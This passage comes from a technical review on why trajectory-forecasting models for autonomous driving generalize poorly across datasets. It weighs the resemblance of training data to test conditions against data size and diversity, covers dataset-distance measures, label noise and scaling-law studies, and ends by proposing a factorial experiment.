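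Chen and colleagues tested whether larger, more varied training data would help on traffic very different from that in the usual datasets. On their Taiwanese recordings, MTR's error was 6.76 after training on nuScenes and 6.71 after training on 30% of Waymo, a subset with more than ten times as many trajectories. Wayformer's error was higher with Waymo (10.75) than with nuScenes (9.37). So Waymo's size and richer mix of manoeuvres did not help there. The small SinD dataset, which has 13,200 tracks filmed by drones over seven hours, brought MTR's error down to 3.30.

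Chen and colleagues credit the drone's viewpoint. A drone records complete tracks, while a car's sensors lose road users behind other vehicles. When the researchers gave MTR the test dataset's list of candidate goals, most of the gap remained, so the list wasn't the main cause. But SinD's traffic also resembles the traffic in the Taiwanese data. Pedestrians and riders make up 62% of road users in SinD and 70% in the Taiwanese data, compared with about 12% in Waymo.

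## Resemblance between training and test data

In the Taiwanese results, MTR performed much better after training on the small SinD dataset than after training on a large share of Waymo, which fits the resemblance explanation. If that explanation is right, the best training set depends on the test conditions. For a German motorway, it would be highD, which has 129,786 samples that drones filmed over German motorways. According to both the size and diversity explanations, it would be Waymo, which has 576,012 samples from American cities.

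A more varied training set often contains the test conditions, so the effect of resemblance is easy to mistake for that of diversity. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* compares training on 63,000 nuPlan scenarios with training on 63,000 drawn at random from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 together, and tests both networks on Argoverse 2. The mixed set gave a 16.5% lower surprise score, which the paper attributes to diversity. But about three-quarters of the pool came from Argoverse 2, so the mixed set also resembled the test data far more. Training on Argoverse 2 alone gave a worse score than the mix, which would favour diversity, but that condition was run only once and the training became unstable. The scores of different networks are also not on a common scale, because surprise is measured in each network's own internal representation.

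### A distance between datasets

Resemblance between two datasets cannot explain why models transfer between them if that transfer is the only evidence of the resemblance. Westny and colleagues therefore measure the distance between datasets before they test any transfer.

One network trains on scenes from all 24 datasets. For each road user, it compresses the past track, the neighbours' movement and any available map into 32 numbers. It must then use these numbers to reconstruct the past track and forecast the future one, so road users who move and interact in similar ways should get similar numbers.

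The team then averages the numbers over each scene and over each dataset to find the dataset's centre. It also calculates a spread, which combines differences between scenes with differences between road users in the same scene. The team represents each dataset as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with that centre and spread.

The distance between two clouds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. With a single number per road user instead of 32, centres $\mu$ and spreads $\sigma$, it is

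$$D(\text{test}\,\|\,\text{train}) = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{test}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2 + (\mu_{\text{test}}-\mu_{\text{train}})^2}{2\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

Two datasets with the same centre and spread have a divergence of zero. If a broad dataset has centre 10 and spread 5, and a narrow one has centre 8 and spread 1, training on the broad dataset and testing on the narrow one gives a divergence of 1.61 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 1.21. Swapping them gives −1.61 + 14.50 − 0.50 = 12.39, about ten times as much. A scene at 20 is only two spreads from the broad centre but twelve from the narrow one, so a network trained on the narrow dataset has had no similar training examples.

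The real datasets show the same asymmetry. The divergence is 358 for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse. This is in line with UniTraj's finding that models trained on Waymo transfer to nuScenes much better than models trained on nuScenes transfer to Waymo.

Only the order of these values means much. Changing how the team stabilised the spreads cut the typical divergence by a factor of 875 but barely changed how divergence related to forecasting error. When the team retrained the embedding network without Waymo and two other datasets, the divergences between nuScenes and Waymo became 134 and 968. The larger divergence was still in the same direction, but the ratio between the two fell from about 100 to 7. With the retrained network, the closest dataset to rounD is openDD, another drone recording of German roundabouts, at 73. Argoverse 2 is at about 1,010,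 which fits the poor performance on rounD of the networks that Schumann and colleagues trained only on Argoverse 2.

### Distance and transfer error

To find out whether the divergence predicts transfer, Westny and colleagues trained a reduced QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23 without further training, giving 552 pairs of training and test datasets. They measured minADE for six predicted paths over three seconds and compared the ranking of these errors with that of the divergences. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a larger divergence always goes with a larger error, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated.

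The correlation was 0.811 (95% confidence interval 0.782 to 0.840). Three measures that give the same distance in both directions reached only 0.41 to 0.48, so much of the information probably comes from direction. The difference in average speed between datasets alone reached 0.624.

The team also tested the divergence as a way to choose training data. For each test dataset, they picked one training dataset by a fixed rule and compared the resulting error with the error from the best available choice.

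| Rule for choosing the training dataset | Average rank among 23 | Among the best three | Average error above the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest divergence | 3.00 | 83.3% | 0.100 m (21%) |
| Closest average speed | 6.29 | 37.5% | 0.335 m (70%) |
| Largest dataset | 9.08 | 20.8% | 0.984 m (243%) |
| Random | 11.9 | 13.2% | 2.59 m (667%) |

Choosing the largest dataset for training beats choosing at random but does much worse than choosing the one closest to the test data. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Waymo is the largest of the 24 datasets and is therefore chosen for every test except its own. The result mostly measures how well one collection of American city driving works as training data for motorways and pavements.

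Westny and colleagues also fitted a regression on the divergence and five simple differences, including dataset size, with a penalty that removes weak predictors. Under the strongest penalties, the regression kept the divergence and the speed difference but dropped size. However, they measured size as the ratio of the training set to the test set, and the number of test examples should not affect the average error. Neither analysis shows the effect of adding more training data from the same source.

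The divergence does not cleanly separate resemblance from diversity either, because variety broadens the training cloud and so lowers the divergence whenever it includes the test conditions. Networks trained on Waymo, Lyft Level 5 or Argoverse 2 transfer well to many datasets, which Westny and colleagues attribute to the broad regions these three cover. Their results are mainly evidence against the value of variety that leaves out the test conditions. For example, networks trained on city traffic had more trouble on motorways than networks trained on motorways had in city traffic.

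### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on data from the target dataset could make the original training data less important. Westny and colleagues pretrained QCNet on several datasets and fine-tuned each copy on the original Argoverse dataset. Pretraining datasets more similar to Argoverse generally led to lower errors after fine-tuning, but the team does not report a correlation for this test.

The correlation of 0.729 that the paper reports after fine-tuning is between dataset distance and forgetting, which is the rise in a network's error on the dataset it learned first. Across 20 pairs of datasets, more distant pairs generally produced more forgetting, with a confidence interval for the correlation of 0.403 to 0.913. This correlation does not measure accuracy on the new dataset, so it cannot show that distance predicts transfer slightly less well after fine-tuning.

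The correlations also depend on the choice of 32 numbers per road user. With 128, the correlation with forgetting rises to 0.874, while the correlation with transfer error without fine-tuning falls to 0.736. Twenty pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the rise.

### What one predictor leaves open

All 552 errors come from one architecture, so they cannot show whether architecture matters. When Schumann and colleagues moved ADAPT and FJMP from Argoverse 2 to rounD, FJMP's error was almost twice ADAPT's, even though the distance between the datasets was the same for both. A different predictor might lose accuracy more slowly as distance grows, or produce a different ranking of the training datasets. Westny and colleagues say that in initial studies their QCNet, cut from 7.66 to 1.35 million parameters, followed the same trends as the full version. This is some evidence that the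 trends do not depend on model size, but they could still depend on architecture.

The range of traffic also inflates the correlation. Five of the 24 datasets record mainly pedestrians, and several others record motorways. Almost any explanation of forecasting errors would predict that a network trained only on walking speeds will fail on a motorway, and such extreme pairs can produce a high correlation even if the measure ranks similar datasets poorly. Choosing between Argoverse 2 and Waymo for a new city is harder than telling these extremes apart. The selection test is better evidence because it compares training sets on the same test data, but the chosen set's error still averaged 21% above the best.

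Some of the 0.811 may also come from tuning, because the team chose the settings for the clouds by their correlation with the same transfer errors the measure is meant to predict. The embedding network was also trained on scenes from every dataset, including the future tracks. A developer entering a new city would need some recordings from it before calculating a distance.

Very different datasets usually differ in sensors, map format and label quality as well as in traffic. Navarro and colleagues avoid this in ControlledShifts by re-splitting one dataset, which also keeps recording quality fixed. Errors still rose on the unseen scenes, so resemblance in roads and traffic probably matters by itself, although some of those scenes may simply be harder.

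### Germany, California and Korea

Demmler and colleagues examine the asymmetry more closely. They call their German–US recordings the L4 dataset, after Level 4 automation, in which a car drives itself within a limited area without a human ready to take over. Besides faster roads, the dataset contains many roundabouts, which are rare in Argoverse 2. In one roundabout, the Argoverse-trained QCNet struggled to keep its predicted paths on the road.

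Training on the other dataset instead of the local one hurt QCNet's performance more on the L4 test than on Argoverse 2, as expected if the L4 dataset covers a wider range of driving. Pretraining on Argoverse 2, which added 250,000 scenarios from American cities, did not lower the error on the L4 test. The team did not train on both datasets at once.

Demmler and colleagues pooled their two regions, and the separate results for each fit the idea of coverage. The Stuttgart-trained network did well in both regions, but the Sunnyvale-trained network had a brier-minFDE of 2.42 in Stuttgart, against 1.34 for the Stuttgart-trained one. Stuttgart's recordings mix country roads and city streets, while Sunnyvale's contain more motorway driving. Demmler and colleagues also attribute the gap to the smaller size of the Sunnyvale set. But too few examples should also have hurt the Sunnyvale-trained network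 in Sunnyvale, where it came close to the Stuttgart-trained one. This comparison is cleaner than the one with Argoverse 2 because the same team recorded and processed both regions.

Adding speed limits, stop lines and details such as each vehicle's size to QCNet's inputs did not help, and its brier-minFDE stayed between 1.29 and 1.30.

*COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from pretraining. The study took a QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 and tested it on 20,739 scenarios from the Korean cities of Daejeon and Sejong.

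| Training | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 only | 0.767 m | 1.460 m |
| Korean data only | 0.540 m | 2.720 m |
| Argoverse 2, then all layers on Korean data | 0.205 m | 0.721 m |
| Argoverse 2, then only the decoder on Korean data | 0.182 m | 0.444 m |

The network's encoder reads the scene, and its decoder produces the forecast. The encoder trained on American streets worked best when the team left it unchanged, so much of what it had learned carried over. Park and colleagues attribute the initial gap to Korean roads and driving. But the task also changed, from forecasting six seconds using five seconds of past movement to forecasting four seconds using two, and a retrained decoder could adapt to that without learning anything about Korea.

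The gain over training on Korean data alone is probably inflated. The network trained only on Korean data has a final error five times its average error, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 times for the others, which may point to a problem in training. The contrast with the L4 result still makes sense, because pretraining on distant data should help most when local data are scarce, and the L4 dataset has more than four times as many scenarios as the Korean one.

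### Clean training tracks and noisy test tracks

Training and test data from the same street can still differ in track quality. The Waymo team explains in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that tracks from a car's own perception system have errors in position and speed, are inconsistent over time, and sometimes split one road user into two or merge two into one. The team therefore labelled its data with a more accurate system that runs off the vehicle, so that modelling could focus on how road users interact.

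A deployed car has no such system, so if the resemblance explanation is right, training on clean tracks is a handicap. Yao and colleagues similarly suspect that differences in noise affected transfer between Waymo and Argoverse 2. Wang and colleagues call for a benchmark that reproduces realistic conditions, including detection and tracking errors.

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) measured the handicap on five transformer models trained on Argoverse 2. They added two kinds of noise to the tracks. The first represents error in the car's own sensors and grows with distance, to a standard deviation of 14 centimetres at 140 metres. The second affects road users the car cannot see itself, whose positions it receives by radio from other vehicles. These reports include the other vehicles' own positioning errors, which have a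 standard deviation of up to 2 metres.

DeMo++, the least sensitive model, had a minADE of 0.61 metres on clean tracks, 0.86 with sensor noise alone and 2.46 with the strongest radio noise. The team describes the models as relatively robust to sensor noise, but it raised DeMo++'s error by 41%, which is not small.

The team then retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive model, on noisy tracks, with the same architectures and training settings. Within the range of noise used in training, their errors rose by less than about 20%. With 5 metres of noise, well beyond that range, the final errors were about 1.5 metres for DeMo++ and 1.8 for Forecast-MAE, compared with 3.0 and 9.8 metres for the original models using a Kalman filter to clean the tracks. The large difference between the two architectures almost disappeared once the training data resembled the test data.

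The test noise came from the same formula as the training noise, which makes this a favourable case. Real satellite positioning errors often drift slowly, and a network cannot average out a drift as easily as errors that change with every reading.

*PPT* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) instead used tracks with realistic flaws. It ran existing detectors over raw sensor recordings, linked the detections into tracks automatically, and trained on the result without smoothing. On an Argoverse 2 test in which the predictor receives the output of a perception system, a model trained on curated labels had a minADE of 2.868 metres, compared with 0.874 metres for the same model trained on automatic tracks from the same dataset. The poorer labels produced better predictions because they resembled the tracks the model received in the test.

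### Label quality against quantity

Xu and colleagues also compared inexpensive labels from the test dataset with high-quality labels from other datasets. The table gives MTR's minADE in metres, this time with clean tracks as test input. The errors were measured on the perception versions of the datasets, so they are not comparable with UniTraj's.

| Training tracks | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo |
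|---|---|---|
| Curated, same dataset | 0.327 | 0.219 |
| Automatic, same dataset | 0.356 | 0.229 |
| Curated, Argoverse 2 | 0.557 | 0.318 |
| Curated, Waymo or nuScenes (whichever is not the test) | 0.625 | 0.577 |

Replacing curated labels with automatic ones worsened performance by 5% to 9%, while moving to another dataset worsened it by at least 45%. The large number of automatic labels may have helped, since several detectors processed the same scenes and each road user could appear several times.

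The team always trained on 15,290 automatic tracks from 100 Waymo scenes and varied only which detectors had produced them. With all four detectors, the average error was 0.273 metres. Leaving out the least accurate detector raised it to 0.305, and leaving out the most accurate raised it to 0.350. Detector accuracy therefore matters, but even the least accurate detector's tracks helped, perhaps because they exposed the network to a different kind of error.

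Automatic tracks can also improve transfer without adding new streets. Xu and colleagues pretrained MTR on automatic tracks from one dataset, fine-tuned it on that dataset's curated labels, and tested it on another. Brier-minFDE improved in five of six cases, with the largest gain from nuScenes to Waymo (1.539 to 0.988). Because the training locations stayed the same, resemblance between places cannot explain the improvement, but less overfitting could.

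Neumeyer, Bijelic and Gavrila (2022), of Delft and Mercedes-Benz, had earlier estimated how much data it takes to make up for poor labels in *Learning to Predict Motion from Raw 3D Object Detections*. They simulated a detector by deleting 15% of the nuScenes training labels and adding position noise of 0.3 metres to the rest. This raised their network's final error from 10.1 to 11.6 metres. Training on the full noisy sets worked about as well as training on 50% to 70% of the clean data, and they conclude that doubling the amount of data should compensate for the noise.

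They did not train on twice as much noisy data, so the conclusion assumes that extra noisy examples help as much as extra clean ones. Their network was also a weak predictor that output a single path, and it received at most three past readings, which made the noise hard to filter. They tested on clean tracks, but a car that receives noisy tracks in use might gain from noisy training, as the *PPT* results suggest.

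Neumeyer and colleagues calculate that two million cars, each driving 43 minutes a day, would record about 163 years of driving every day. nuPlan, the largest public dataset at the time, contained 0.2 years. If the estimate is even roughly right, poor labels are a small problem for a car maker.

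## Evidence from very large training runs

Car makers and robotaxi companies can record far more driving than any public dataset contains, and a few have published results from training on it. They usually report a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as model size, training data or training compute grows. These studies almost always measure accuracy on ordinary driving, so they provide only indirect evidence about robustness.

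### Scaling laws and equal compute

Most scaling laws are power laws. At the robotaxi company Cruise, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2024), in *DriveGPT*, trained a motion model on up to 120 million driving samples and found that its loss $L$ fell with the number of samples $D$ roughly as

$$L \propto D^{-0.102} .$$

The training loss here is high when the model gives a low probability to the move the road user actually made. With this exponent, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 7%. The team estimates that a further 10% improvement would take another 350 million samples.

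The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of examples processed. A developer with a fixed computation budget therefore has to choose between a large model and a long training run. A budget that trains a model of 10 million parameters on 100 million examples would train one of 20 million parameters on only 50 million. To find the best size, researchers train models of many sizes on the same budget, plot the final loss against size, and pick the size with the lowest loss. The curve is U-shaped because very small models lack the capacity to fit the data and very large ones are trained on too few examples. Researchers then repeat this with larger budgets to see how the best size grows.

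### Waymo's 84 models

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied this method at Waymo to 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters and seven compute budgets. All are transformers from one family and describe the scene in a single coordinate frame centred on the recording vehicle. They forecast eight road users together, one short movement at a time, much as a language model produces text word by word.

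The training data cover 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as the 104,000 scenarios of the public Waymo dataset. The team split this driving into 541 million training examples. Each example covers 16 seconds, with 5 seconds of past and 11 seconds of future movement, and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring examples share 14.5 seconds. The data therefore contain much less distinct driving than the number of examples suggests.

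With the best model size at each budget, the loss followed a power law in compute $C$ plus a constant:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty, \qquad b < 0 .$$

A power law without the constant fitted clearly worse. The constant could come from the unpredictability of traffic itself, which no model can remove. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from the limited amount of data, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of the scene that the models receive.

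The best number of parameters grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.63}$, and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The team summarises this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, though the margins of error on the exponents allow a ratio from 1.1 to 1.9. Some runs went through the recordings more than once, so the increase in examples partly reflects longer training on the same driving.

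Because the model and the data grow together along this curve, the curve cannot show how much of the improvement comes from either. The formula that the team starts from makes the difficulty clear. For $N$ parameters and $D$ examples,

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} ,$$

where $E$ is the lowest loss possible and the other letters are constants to be fitted. A developer who only adds data shrinks the last term towards zero, and the loss stalls at $E + A/N^{\alpha}$. One who only enlarges the model stalls at $E + B/D^{\beta}$. Whichever was scarcer at the start will look like the main cause of any improvement.

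At equal compute, the best language model has about 50 times as many parameters as the best predictor, so much more of a predictor's compute should go to processing examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to learn the less common manoeuvres. If they are right, a smaller dataset with more unusual scenes could replace much of the data, and diversity would explain part of the apparent effect of size. They did not test this. They had also already filtered their recordings for interesting and diverse scenes, so their results show the effect of enlarging a curated dataset.

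### From lower loss to better driving

A lower loss is useful only if it improves the forecasts and the driving. Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 64 possible futures from each model and grouped them into 12 paths. Both the minADE and an average error weighted by the paths' probabilities fell as compute grew, though the team warns that it tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a power law for either. Sampling more futures at test time also improved the scores, and up to a point it let small models match larger ones. Comparisons of model sizes therefore need to use the same number of samples.

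To test driving, the team briefly retrained the models to plan the self-driving car's path and had them drive for 30 seconds at a time in a simulator, where some of the other road users reacted to the car. (This is closed-loop testing, while comparing forecasts with a recording is open-loop.) A drive failed if the car caused a collision or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as compute grew, in a curve like the one for the loss. The failure count doesn't show how much safer the larger models were, because it includes drives that were only slower or faster than the human's.

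Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reached a different conclusion with a planner that works directly from camera and lidar data. They trained it on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations recorded for the Chinese car maker Li Auto. Open-loop error followed a power law, falling by about 12% with each doubling of the data. In a simulator, safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, but their growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

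Baniodeh and colleagues attribute such disagreements in earlier work to comparisons between models that differ in many ways at once. Zheng and colleagues changed only the amount of data, so that can't be the reason here. Because they kept the same network, its capacity may have become the limit, as the formula above would predict. But its open-loop error was still falling, and the simulator test used only 100 scenes. In a third study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), each multiplication of the data brought roughly steady gains in both kinds of test, according to the summary in *DriveVLA-W0* (2025).

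*New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo's blog post about its study, makes a stronger claim than the researchers do. It says the simulator result suggests that more data and compute can improve real-world driving, and that developers can begin to know this "with certainty", although the researchers did not test any model on a road.

### Learning from other drivers

Recordings contain many more surrounding road users than self-driving cars, so it would help if a model could learn to drive by watching them. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on eight road users per scene, excluding the recording vehicle, and tested them on scenes that included it. The models forecast the recording vehicle reasonably well, and their loss on it fell with compute at a similar rate to the loss of models trained with it. The team estimates that ten miles of watching other drivers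 are as useful for training as two to three miles of recorded driving by the vehicle itself.

This is the closest the Waymo study comes to testing a model on something absent from its training data. The test is mild because the streets and sensors stay the same, and the vehicle's own track is easier to forecast because it has no perception noise. The recordings also all come from Waymo cars, so the models learned from drivers who were near a Waymo car.

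### Where a larger model stops helping

Huang and colleagues varied data and model size separately, so their results show how the two interact, which Waymo's curve does not. With up to 21 million samples, model size hardly affected the loss. With 42 million samples, larger models did better up to 12 million parameters, and with 120 million samples, up to about 94 million parameters. Beyond those sizes, the loss levelled off and the models eventually overfitted. This agrees with UniTraj's finding that larger models gain more from pooled data, but it doesn't fit the formula above, in which a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however little data there is.

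Over the ranges tested, adding training data improved results more than enlarging the model. Increasing the training data from 2.2 million to 120 million samples cut the minADE of a model with 26 million parameters by 51% and its collision rate by 80%. With all 120 million samples, increasing the model's size from 8 million to 94 million parameters cut the same measures by 6% and 11%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on the public Waymo dataset in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, which tests which components of language models also work for generating traffic movements. They used 10% of the data, all of it, and an augmented set in which the forecast starts at eight different moments of each recording. The table gives the loss on scenes not used in training.

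| Parameters, in millions | 10% of the data | All the data | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| 3.7 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| 5.3 | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 11.6 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

Increasing the model size from 0.8 to 3.7 million parameters helped at every amount of data. Tripling the size after that changed the loss by at most 0.02. On the augmented data, the largest model reached a loss of 1.37 on its training scenes but 1.49 on new ones, a clear sign of overfitting. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models bring significant gains when there is enough data, but their own data was enough only for models of up to about 5 million parameters.

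The source of the extra examples mattered too. Going from 10% to all of the recordings helped the three larger models slightly more than the smallest. Augmentation, which started each recording at eight different moments, lowered the loss of the smallest model by 0.08 but did not lower that of the largest, apparently because the largest had already learned most of what the recordings contain.

Scale can also change which architecture looks best. Wang and colleagues compared encoding each movement in one coordinate frame for the whole scene with encoding it in the road user's own frame. With 10% of the data, the average error over eight seconds was 4.11 metres for the shared frame and 3.84 for the road user's own frame. With all the data, the errors were 3.20 and 3.13 metres, so ten times as much data removed about three-quarters of the advantage. In the Cruise study, a decoder that produces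 the whole path at once outperformed the step-by-step decoder in small models but did worse above 8 million parameters. A ranking of architectures on one public dataset may therefore not hold for a company with fifty times as much data. Neither team tested whether scale also changes which architecture is most robust.

Larger models can also fail in new ways. Kapania (2025), in *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?*, describes how the robotaxi developer Motional made its production model five times larger. This raised the risk of unrealistic forecasts, such as predicting that a car slowing for a stop sign would parallel park. Motional had also expanded its training data 40-fold and improved its on-road comfort scores by nearly 50%, but it chose many of the new examples because they showed critical situations such as jaywalking, so the size and variety of the data changed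 together.

### Rare events and unfamiliar places

Baniodeh and colleagues did not perturb the inputs, score rare events separately or hold a city out of training, and they left the effect of the geographic mix to future work. Some other large studies do test situations that are rare in the training data or missing from it.

Zheng and colleagues sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 types of scenario and picked two on which their planner did badly. They then added more examples of each type while keeping the total constant, so any gain came from the mix. For one type, involving lane changes, going from 4,972 to 21,836 examples cut the average error by 33%, from 0.788 to 0.529. According to their power law, untargeted data would have to grow about eightfold for the same improvement, which means more than 14 million extra demonstrations instead of 17,000 extra lane-change examples. The comparison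 is rough, because the law describes the average over all scenarios.

Zheng and colleagues also removed two types of scenario from training: steering round an obstacle on a motorway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the planner did worse on these than on similar familiar scenarios. With 2 million, most of the gap closed. The researchers suggest that the planner combined skills it had learned separately, such as driving fast and avoiding obstacles at low speed. In the UniTraj experiments, by contrast, extra data did not reduce AutoBot's drop in accuracy on other datasets. Extra data may help more with new combinations of familiar situations than with another company's maps and tracks.

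In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to imitate drivers, using between 100 and 80,000 Waymo scenes, and then randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. When all the other vehicles were removed, the model left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although driving should have become easier. The decline was smaller with more training data, in line with the Waymo deletion test on MultiPath++.

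More data helped less with spotting danger. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activations to recover its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. With more data, the network got better at discounting distant vehicles but still did not single out approaching ones. Before collisions, the signal for the dangerous vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Overall driving performance levelled off at around 20,000 scenes, so more recordings of the same kind seem unlikely to fix the problem.

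Two other studies from 2026 choose data by the situations they contain. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate scaling law to each category of data and repeatedly adds data from the category with the largest predicted gain. The resulting planner beat planners trained with other selection methods while using up to 80% less data. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary videos into artificial training scenes of rare events. Adding these scenes made driving in such events more robust, but the size of the improvement depended on how closely the scenes matched the target events, as the resemblance explanation predicts.

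There is less evidence about performance in new places. Huang and colleagues pretrained their model on 120 million samples from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, then fine-tuned it on the public Waymo dataset. Compared with training on Waymo alone, this lowered minADE by less than 1% and the miss rate by 3%. Because the model was fine-tuned on Waymo data, the result is weak evidence of how well it would forecast motion in a city absent from its training data.

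In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo credits scaling laws for part of its progress but says it relies on simulation to find rare events, because it cannot encounter all of them on the road. It gives no figures for how larger models or datasets affect performance in those events.

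## An experiment that could separate the causes

Most studies so far changed several things at once, some on purpose and some by accident. The table lists both kinds of change for the main studies.

| Study | Varied on purpose | Held fixed | Changed along with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann and colleagues | Four models, three training regimes | Test scenes, forecasting task | Parameter counts and training recipes; the size, country and recording instrument of the data |
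| Roelofs and colleagues, model comparison | Three architectures, two training targets | Waymo training scenes | Parameter counts (15 to 125 million), coordinate frame |
| Roelofs and colleagues, data comparison | Share of Waymo, from 10% to 100% | MultiPath++, mix of scenes | Little, but the test covers one architecture |
| Navarro and colleagues | Four models, three kinds of shift | Source and format of the recordings | Parameter counts (1.5 to 27.2 million); chance, with one run per split |
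| Yao and colleagues | Path format, use of other road users, direction of transfer | Length of past and future, map features | Parameter counts (0.3 to 7.6 million); size, noise and difficulty of the data |
| Feng and colleagues, full datasets | Three models, four training sets | Input format, forecasting task | Parameter counts; size, variety, sensors and maps of the data |
| Feng and colleagues, matched datasets | Source of 30,000 examples | AutoBot, number of examples per source | Variety, resemblance to the test data, sensors, maps |
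| Westny and colleagues | 24 training datasets | One small QCNet, three-second test | Size, variety and sensors of the data |
| Ye and colleagues | Coordinates, in five models | Argoverse scenes | Little, but lane shape largely defined the test |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Parameter count, number of examples | Model family, source of recordings | Larger models saw fewer examples at each budget; no robustness test |

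No study in the table varied the number of training examples and their mix separately for more than one architecture. Roelofs and colleagues studied both architecture and dataset size, but varied the size only for MultiPath++. Nobody knows whether Wayformer would lose as much robustness as MultiPath++ if it trained on a tenth of the Waymo scenes.

Schumann's and Feng's teams trained every model on every training set. Their results still cannot separate the causes, because the models differ from one another in several ways at once, and so do the datasets.

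### Factorial designs and interactions

A factorial design is an experiment that tests every combination of its factors. The invented numbers below show why the combinations matter. They give the error, in metres, of two imaginary models in a city that neither was trained on.

| Invented numbers | Small training set | Large training set | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
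| Model Q | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A team with only the small training set finds that P beats Q by 0.6 metres and credits P's architecture. A team with the large set finds that Q beats P by 0.1 metres and concludes that architecture hardly matters. Both measurements are correct, because the effect of the architecture depends on the data. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Its size here is the difference between Q's and P's gains from the larger set, 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 metres.

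Changing one factor at a time misses this interaction. Suppose a team starts with P and the small set. Switching to Q raises the error by 0.6 metres, and switching to the large set lowers it by 0.6, so the team would expect the two changes together to leave the error at 2.0 metres. Q trained on the large set actually has an error of 1.3 metres, the lowest in the table, but the team never trains that combination.

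Some interactions depend on the scale used to measure the gains. If more data cut one model's error from 2 metres to 1 and another's from 3 to 1.5, the gains would differ in metres, but both errors would have halved, so there would be no interaction on a percentage scale. But switching to percentages cannot remove the interaction in the table, because the ranking of the models reverses.

The UniTraj results include one case where architecture and training data interact and one where they barely do. On the Argoverse 2 test, MTR's brier-minFDE is 0.43 lower than AutoBot's when both train on Argoverse 2, but 0.40 higher when both train on Waymo. On the nuScenes test, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 lowers the error by similar amounts for all three models: 0.62 for MTR, 0.62 for AutoBot and 0.57 for Wayformer. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the 0.83 swing on the Argoverse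 2 test is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Training sets that separate number from mix

A better experiment would use training sets that differ in one respect at a time. Argoverse 2 suits this because a single fleet recorded all six of its cities, so sensors and map format stay the same. Two cities stay out of training entirely and serve as tests. The other four supply seven training sets:

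| Mix | 5,000 scenes | 20,000 scenes | 80,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A only | Yes | Yes | – |
| City B only | Yes | Yes | – |
| All four cities, in fixed proportions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the number of examples changes along a row, and only the mix changes down a column. Argoverse 2 has about 33,000 training scenes per city on average, so its larger cities should have at least 20,000 each. Every model would train on one road user per scene, which would make the number of scenes equal to the number of trajectories and remove the differences in augmentation that complicated the comparison of QCNet with Forecast-MAE.

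Before testing any model, the team would use Westny and colleagues' method to measure the distance from each training set to each test set. Random samples of 5,000 and 20,000 scenes from one city should be about equally far from any test city, so the team can vary the number of examples with little change in distance.

Diversity and resemblance are harder to separate, because a broad mix often contains the test conditions. The team should therefore choose a City A that resembles one of the test cities more closely than the four-city mix does. Training on the four-city mix should still give the lower error in that test city if diversity matters most, while training on City A should if resemblance matters most. If no city meets this condition, the team could replace City A's data with individual scenes that resemble the test city.

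A robotics study used matched training sets in the same way. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) first compared a model trained on 200 recordings with one trained on 300 that included longer sensor outages, so both the number and the mix of recordings changed. A follow-up gave every version 300 recordings and kept the architecture and optimizer fixed. The benefit of training on long outages depended on the architecture and on the test. A mix that helped when several sensors degraded at once could worsen performance during a single long outage.

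### Models of equal size, and one model at several sizes

ADAPT, AutoBot, QCNet and Wayformer would be enough to start with, each at about 1.5 million parameters. The published ADAPT and AutoBot are already that small, and Westny's team cut QCNet to 1.35 million, but Wayformer would have to be made smaller. Wayformer would also be trained at 5 and 15 million parameters to measure the effect of capacity within one architecture, for a total of six models.

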